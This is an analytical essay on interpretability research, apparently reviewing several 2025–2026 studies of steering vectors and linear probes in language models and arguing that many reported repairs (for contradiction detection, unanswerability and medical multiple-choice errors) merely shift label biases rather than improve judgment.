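Even a constant shift can raise accuracy a lot. Suppose the gap averages −2 for contradictory pairs and −6 for entailed pairs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The unsteered model then answers "entailment" almost every time, although its logits separate the two groups well.

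| Added to the gap | Contradictory pairs correct | Entailed pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 98% |
| 6 | 100% | 50% |

Adding 4 puts the boundary between the labels in the right place, and adding 6 moves it too far. The gap's AUROC is 0.998 in all three rows, because adding a constant does not change the order of the examples. Higher accuracy after steering is therefore weak evidence that the model has become better at distinguishing contradictions. A higher AUROC would be stronger evidence.

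### An apparent repair

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, tested 18 models on sentence pairs generated from templates. Half the templates produce entailments, such as "Alice is a friend of Bob" followed by "Bob is a friend of Alice". The other half produce pairs labeled "contradiction". In one type, "Alice is married to Bob" is followed by "Alice is married to Alice". In another, the first text places Alice next to Bob and Bob next to Charlie, and the second places Alice next to Charlie.

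The dataset has no "neither" label, so it counts the seating pairs as contradictions. Their second text is only unsupported, because three people at a small round table all sit next to one another. These pairs make up 42% of the supposed contradictions in the main test. A model could also identify the marriage pairs from the repeated name alone, because nobody can be married to herself, whatever the first sentence says.

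The main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, labelled 99.7% of the 11,427 entailed pairs correctly and none of the 4,957 others. Yuan and Vlachos call this contradiction blindness. In a larger test, 12 of the 18 models labelled fewer than 1% of the contradictions correctly. Five of those 12 also labelled fewer than 10% of the entailments correctly, so they failed at the task as a whole. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B had the opposite bias, labelling 89% of contradictions but only 5% of entailments correctly. Much of the pattern could therefore come from preferences for one label or from replies in the wrong format.

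To steer the main model, Yuan and Vlachos took the average activation from successful examples at layer 13 of 16 and subtracted the average from failed ones. They scaled the result to length 1 and added it with a strength of 1.5 to the tokens the model generated. Accuracy on the contradictory pairs reached 100%, with no new errors on the entailed ones. But they added the vector only to pairs whose correct label was "contradiction", so a vector that made the model answer "contradiction" whenever it was added would also get a perfect score.

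### The transfer test and the logit bias

Their transfer test removes the restriction and applies the vector to rules the model already handles. On 500 entailed pairs, the vector raised the number that the model called contradictions from 2 to 298 and lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. On MNLI, a dataset of more natural sentence pairs, a vector built from the model's failures similarly lowered accuracy to 35.4% on a subset where it had been at least 95%.

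They also compared steering with a direct logit bias, which adds a constant to the label's logit and doesn't change the activations. They set the constant to 3 to match the steering vector's effect on the logits, then tested both interventions on 100 questions from each of three other reasoning benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Steering vector | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
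| SpartQA (spatial relations) | 71% | 29% | 29% |
| ProntoQA (chains of deduction) | 54% | 46% | 46% |

In each row, the unsteered and steered accuracies add up to 100%, because the model went from answering "entailment" every time to answering "contradiction" every time. Any intervention that flips every answer would produce the same numbers, including one that changed the model's judgment of every pair, so the matching accuracies don't show that the vector and the logit bias work the same way.

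Yuan and Vlachos tested adding the vector at different token positions, using a model that wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Adding it only at the label had the full effect, while adding it only during the reasoning corrected no contradictions. The vector therefore changes the choice of label directly, rather than by changing the reasoning the model writes.

The transfer test can detect a bias that is too strong but can miss a well-chosen one. Yuan and Vlachos classify an intervention as a genuine repair if accuracy on the rules the model already handled stays at 95% or more. A shift of 4 in the earlier example would pass this test, although it only moves the boundary between the labels.

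Their data may contain such a case. When they compared steering strengths by applying the vector to all pairs, accuracy was 100% at strengths from 0.25 to 1 and 68.3% at 1.5 and 2. Yet they write that no strength corrected the contradictions without damaging the entailments. The appendix suggests that the 100% covers only contradictory pairs, but the unsteered figure in the same column, 69.6%, is the model's accuracy on all pairs. If the 100% also covers all pairs, the model's logits already separated contradictions from entailments, and a strength of 1.5 moved the boundary too far.

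The 68.3% does not fit the transfer test either. If every contradictory pair was correct at that strength, about 55% of the entailed pairs must also have been correct, but only 40.4% were correct in the sample of 500.

### What counted as success

The meaning of the vector depends on which examples counted as successes, and the paper describes them in two incompatible ways. According to its discussion of a control experiment, the successes were almost all entailed pairs and the failures almost all contradictory ones. The model answered "entailment" to both, so the vector would reflect a difference between inputs rather than outputs, and would be a crude contradiction direction with its sign reversed.

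According to the appendix, both groups consisted of contradictory pairs. The model labelled 100 of them correctly when the prompt included worked examples, and it labelled another 100 wrongly without them. The correctly labelled pairs therefore end in the word "contradiction" and the wrongly labelled ones in "entailment", so the vector contains the difference between the two labels. It also contains whatever the worked examples change in the activations.

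Steering with the vector promoted "contradiction", which fits the appendix's description better than the main text's. The appendix subtracts failures from successes, which should give a vector that promotes "contradiction" if the successes ended in that word. The main text gives the vector as roughly the entailment average minus the contradiction average, which should promote "entailment", so the sign in that formula is probably wrong.

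A control with shuffled labels is hard to reconcile with either account. Yuan and Vlachos assigned the labels "success" and "failure" at random, and the resulting vector still made the model label every contradictory pair correctly. They attribute this to the close link between success and label, but shuffling breaks that link. Both groups then have the same expected average activation, so the vector reflects only sampling noise, which scaling to length 1 magnifies. The noise might lie along the label direction if activations vary a lot along it, but it would be as likely to point towards "entailment" as towards "contradiction".

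The probes in the study also tracked success, and for the main model success nearly coincided with entailment, so a probe could do well by detecting the templates. Yuan and Vlachos trained linear probes on early layers and tested them on late ones, where the error for the main model rose from 0.75% to 86.1%. Each layer changes the activations, so an early probe can fail on late activations even if they still contain the information.

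The class balance may explain the size of the error. Judging by the paper's counts, about 85% of the main model's examples were failures, so a probe that labeled every late activation a success would be wrong about 85% of the time.

Yuan and Vlachos recommend measuring the cosine between a steering vector and the difference between the label rows, but leave this to future work. Their evidence that the vector promotes a label comes from the model's behaviour.

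### Reversing the labels

A more direct test would use one vector with two prompts. The first asks for "Yes" if the texts contradict each other and "No" otherwise, and the second reverses the labels. Suppose the vector raises the "Yes" logit relative to "No" by s₁ under the first prompt and by s₂ under the second. Then

label effect = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

judgment effect = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

A vector that only promotes "Yes" might give +3 under both prompts, so its judgment effect would be zero. A vector that pushes the model towards judging the texts contradictory would give +3 under one prompt and −3 under the other. Yuan and Vlachos found that the main model still missed every contradiction when they changed the labels to "Yes" and "No" or to "A" and "B", but they don't report testing a fixed vector with reversed labels.

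A large judgment effect would show that the model had become better at the task only if the AUROC also rose, because the vector could push the model towards judging every pair contradictory.

### Questions that a passage cannot answer

The strongest positive result concerns a related judgment, whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT on four question-answering datasets. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer. At every layer, and at each of the last few token positions before the reply, they computed the difference in mean activation between unanswerable and answerable questions. They then added each direction separately and kept the one that most increased the log odds of "un", the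 first token of "unanswerable".

The chosen directions, which came from layers near the middle of the models, detected unanswerable questions well. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average F1 score over the two classes was 84% for Llama and 82% for Gemma. Logistic regression did slightly better, at 87% and 88%, but on other datasets the share of unanswerable questions it detected fell by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the directions. Refitting the threshold for each dataset brought the directions' F1 scores to within 3 points of the scores for directions fitted on that dataset.

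The directions also detected unanswerable questions that the models missed. With the same prompt, the models abstained on an average of 64% of the unanswerable test questions, while the directions flagged 83%. Some of this advantage may come from the directions' fitted threshold, which the models' replies lacked.

The same directions did much worse at detecting false presuppositions. On CREPE, Yu and colleagues' collection of Reddit questions, the directions reached an F1 of only 59 to 62%, even with a refitted threshold. Random guessing on a balanced sample would score about 50%. A direction for "the passage lacks the answer" is therefore of little use for detecting false assumptions in a question, which are closer to contradiction than a missing answer is.

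In the steering experiment, Lavi and colleagues added the direction at the layer and position where they had found it, with strengths from −2 to 2. The table shows how often the models abstained, averaged over the datasets.

| Strength | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |
| +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

The direction clearly affects abstention. But at a strength of +2, the models refused to answer almost every question, including those whose answer was in the passage. The vector may have made the models judge every passage insufficient, or it may have increased a general tendency to abstain. Either would produce these numbers. The selection method is evidence for the second, because it favoured directions that promoted the token "un", whatever the reason.

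Reversing the labels would help separate the two explanations. Half the prompts could use "A" to mean that the passage lacks the answer, and the other half could use "B". A vector that changed the judgment would promote a different letter in each half.

Lavi and colleagues also write that ablating the direction pushes the models to answer even when the passage is insufficient. Their experiment subtracts a fixed amount of the direction (see the row for −2) rather than removing each activation's component along it. It shows that moving activations away from "unanswerable" reduces abstention, but not that the models need the direction to abstain. Even at −2, the models abstained almost ten times as often on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, so they still had some information about which questions were answerable.

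### Errors that steering did not correct

A probe may detect errors without giving a direction that corrects them. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, investigated this with multiple-choice medical questions. Liu had Llama-3.1-8B write ten replies to each question, with reasoning, and classed a wrong reply as "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and at least 60% of the replies to that question were correct. Over 99% of the wrong replies were longer than 200 tokens, so in practice "overthinking" means a wrong reply to a question the model usually gets right.

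A probe at the last token of the reply separated overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. The abstract calls this balanced accuracy, but the detailed results list balanced accuracy as 62.3%. Always guessing the more common type of error would be right 66.7% of the time, and the probe found only 34% of the overthinking errors. Separating overthinking errors from correct replies was easier, with 81.5% accuracy.

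Liu then tried 29 steering set-ups on 1,273 test questions, using differences of means, probe weights, subspaces of up to five dimensions and several layers at once. None reliably improved accuracy. Vectors specific to each type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Adding the component that the error types shared, which points from wrong replies towards correct ones, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

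In the conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38 to 56% of the answers and shifted them towards one dominant option. As with the contradiction vector, the intervention seems to have favoured a particular output regardless of the question.

Liu suggests that the error directions overlap with directions the model needs for the task. As evidence, erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing ten random directions raised it by an average of 0.3. The abstract calls this erasure LEACE, but the experiment used a simpler projection along the difference of means. The full LEACE method remains untested, according to a footnote.

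A more basic obstacle is that a vector averaged over many questions can't specify which option to choose, since the correct option is A for some questions and C for others. At best the vector represents "this answer is correct", and adding that to an activation does not supply the correct answer. A small neural network that computed a different change for each activation did raise accuracy by 2.8 points, but it made 104 correct answers wrong while fixing 140 wrong ones.

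The signal was still useful for deciding when to trust the model. Liu used a correctness probe to discard the 40% of answers with the lowest scores, and accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points. A contradiction probe could similarly be useful as a detector even if its direction didn't work for steering.

### Predicting where steering works

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes using the logit lens to find steerable concepts and layers. The measure is the share of prompts for which the lens at a given layer ranks the correct next token first:

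A_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts with argmax_v [u_v · norm(h_ℓ)] = correct token

Billa tested this on 24 concepts with two possible answers each. In each of five models, steering with a difference of means could raise the probability of a target token much more for concepts with a higher peak A_lin, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. For continents, the peak was about 0.7, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the peak was below 0.05 and the increase typically below 0.01.

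Both A_lin and the steering outcome it predicts concern output words. If applying the unembedding matrix to a layer's activation already gives the right word, moving that activation towards the average for "Asia" should make the word "Asia" more likely. Likewise, a layer with a high A_lin for "contradiction" would be a good layer to steer to make that label more likely. A_lin can therefore predict whether steering will change a verdict, but not whether the new verdict will be more accurate.

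In Gemma-2-2B, lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 for five sets of prompts, including arithmetic and geography, and steering worked only in later layers. General behaviours may differ, since Billa's own refusal demonstration and the unanswerability directions each worked at a middle layer.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, looks for predictors in the training data instead. It covers 36 datasets on the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. If δᵢ is the difference between the activations for the i-th pair of training prompts, and v is the average of these differences, their agreement is

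mean over i of cos(δᵢ, v)

Steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement and for those whose positive and negative examples were further apart along v. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

High agreement does not show what the direction represents. In Armstrong and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, the presence of an answer was a more consistent signal than its correctness. If every positive example in a contradiction dataset ends in "contradiction" and every negative one in "entailment", the labels alone could produce high agreement. Braun's measure could then predict that the direction will reliably steer the label.

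### A separate direction for each question

If an averaged vector can't specify the answer to a particular question, a vector made for that question might. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tests this on 25 reasoning tasks. The researchers took the activations from a model's written reasoning about a question and patched them, one at a time, into a prompt that asked for the answer alone. They sorted the activations by whether the patched model then gave the correct answer. If c⁺ is the average of those that worked and c⁻ the average of those that failed, the question's direction is

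d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

They then rotated the last activation of the direct prompt until it pointed along d, while keeping its length:

h′ = ‖h‖ · d / ‖d‖

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct prompt with the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct prompt with the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |
| Direct prompt with the average of the failed activations | 9% | 16% |

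The average direction for a task gave no improvement, even on the questions used to compute it. This fits Liu's finding that a fixed vector failed to correct answers that differed between questions.

The 85% and 86% accuracies cannot be fairly compared with the accuracy of written reasoning, because the researchers used the correct answer to build each direction. For a true-or-false question, some activations might lead to "True" and others to "False", and the sorting would keep those that led to the correct answer. The rotation also replaces the whole activation, apart from its length, with one already selected for producing the correct answer. When the researchers tried to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy fell to the level of direct answers.

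The directions seem to carry more than a final answer. On arithmetic tasks, the models wrote out short intermediate steps, using 39 to 66 tokens, compared with 140 to 260 for ordinary written reasoning. On questions that needed no calculation, they often answered within a few tokens.

Many pairs of texts share the same contradiction verdict, so averaging does not necessarily cancel the signal, as it does in tasks where the correct answers differ. But adding the average to every activation pushes all pairs towards the same verdict. To correct both missed contradictions and false ones, the intervention would have to depend on how the two texts relate.

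### Patching along a dormant path

Some interventions change the output through a path that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem in experiments that patch only part of an activation, such as its component along one direction.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for contradictory answers and −1 for consistent ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but if it were positive, later layers would produce the verdict "contradiction". The direction v̂ = (1, 1)/√2 separates the two classes perfectly because of the first coordinate.

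Now take the activation for a consistent answer, (−1, 0), and replace its component along v̂ with the one from a contradictory answer, (1, 0):

h′ = h + [v̂ · (h_source − h)] v̂ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, so the model outputs "contradiction". A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses the signal that the probe detects. Copying the entire activation from the contradictory answer would not have changed the output, because that activation's second coordinate is also 0. The patch combined an unused signal with a dormant path and produced an activation that occurs in neither run.

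Steering along v̂ has the same problem. The difference of means, (2, 0), avoids it in this example because it includes only what differs between the classes. The risk is higher for probe weights, which can include coordinates that do not differ between the classes, and for directions optimised for their effect on the output. Researchers can check for this problem by patching the whole activation at the same layer and position. If that has a much weaker effect than patching only the one direction, the direction probably works through a dormant path.
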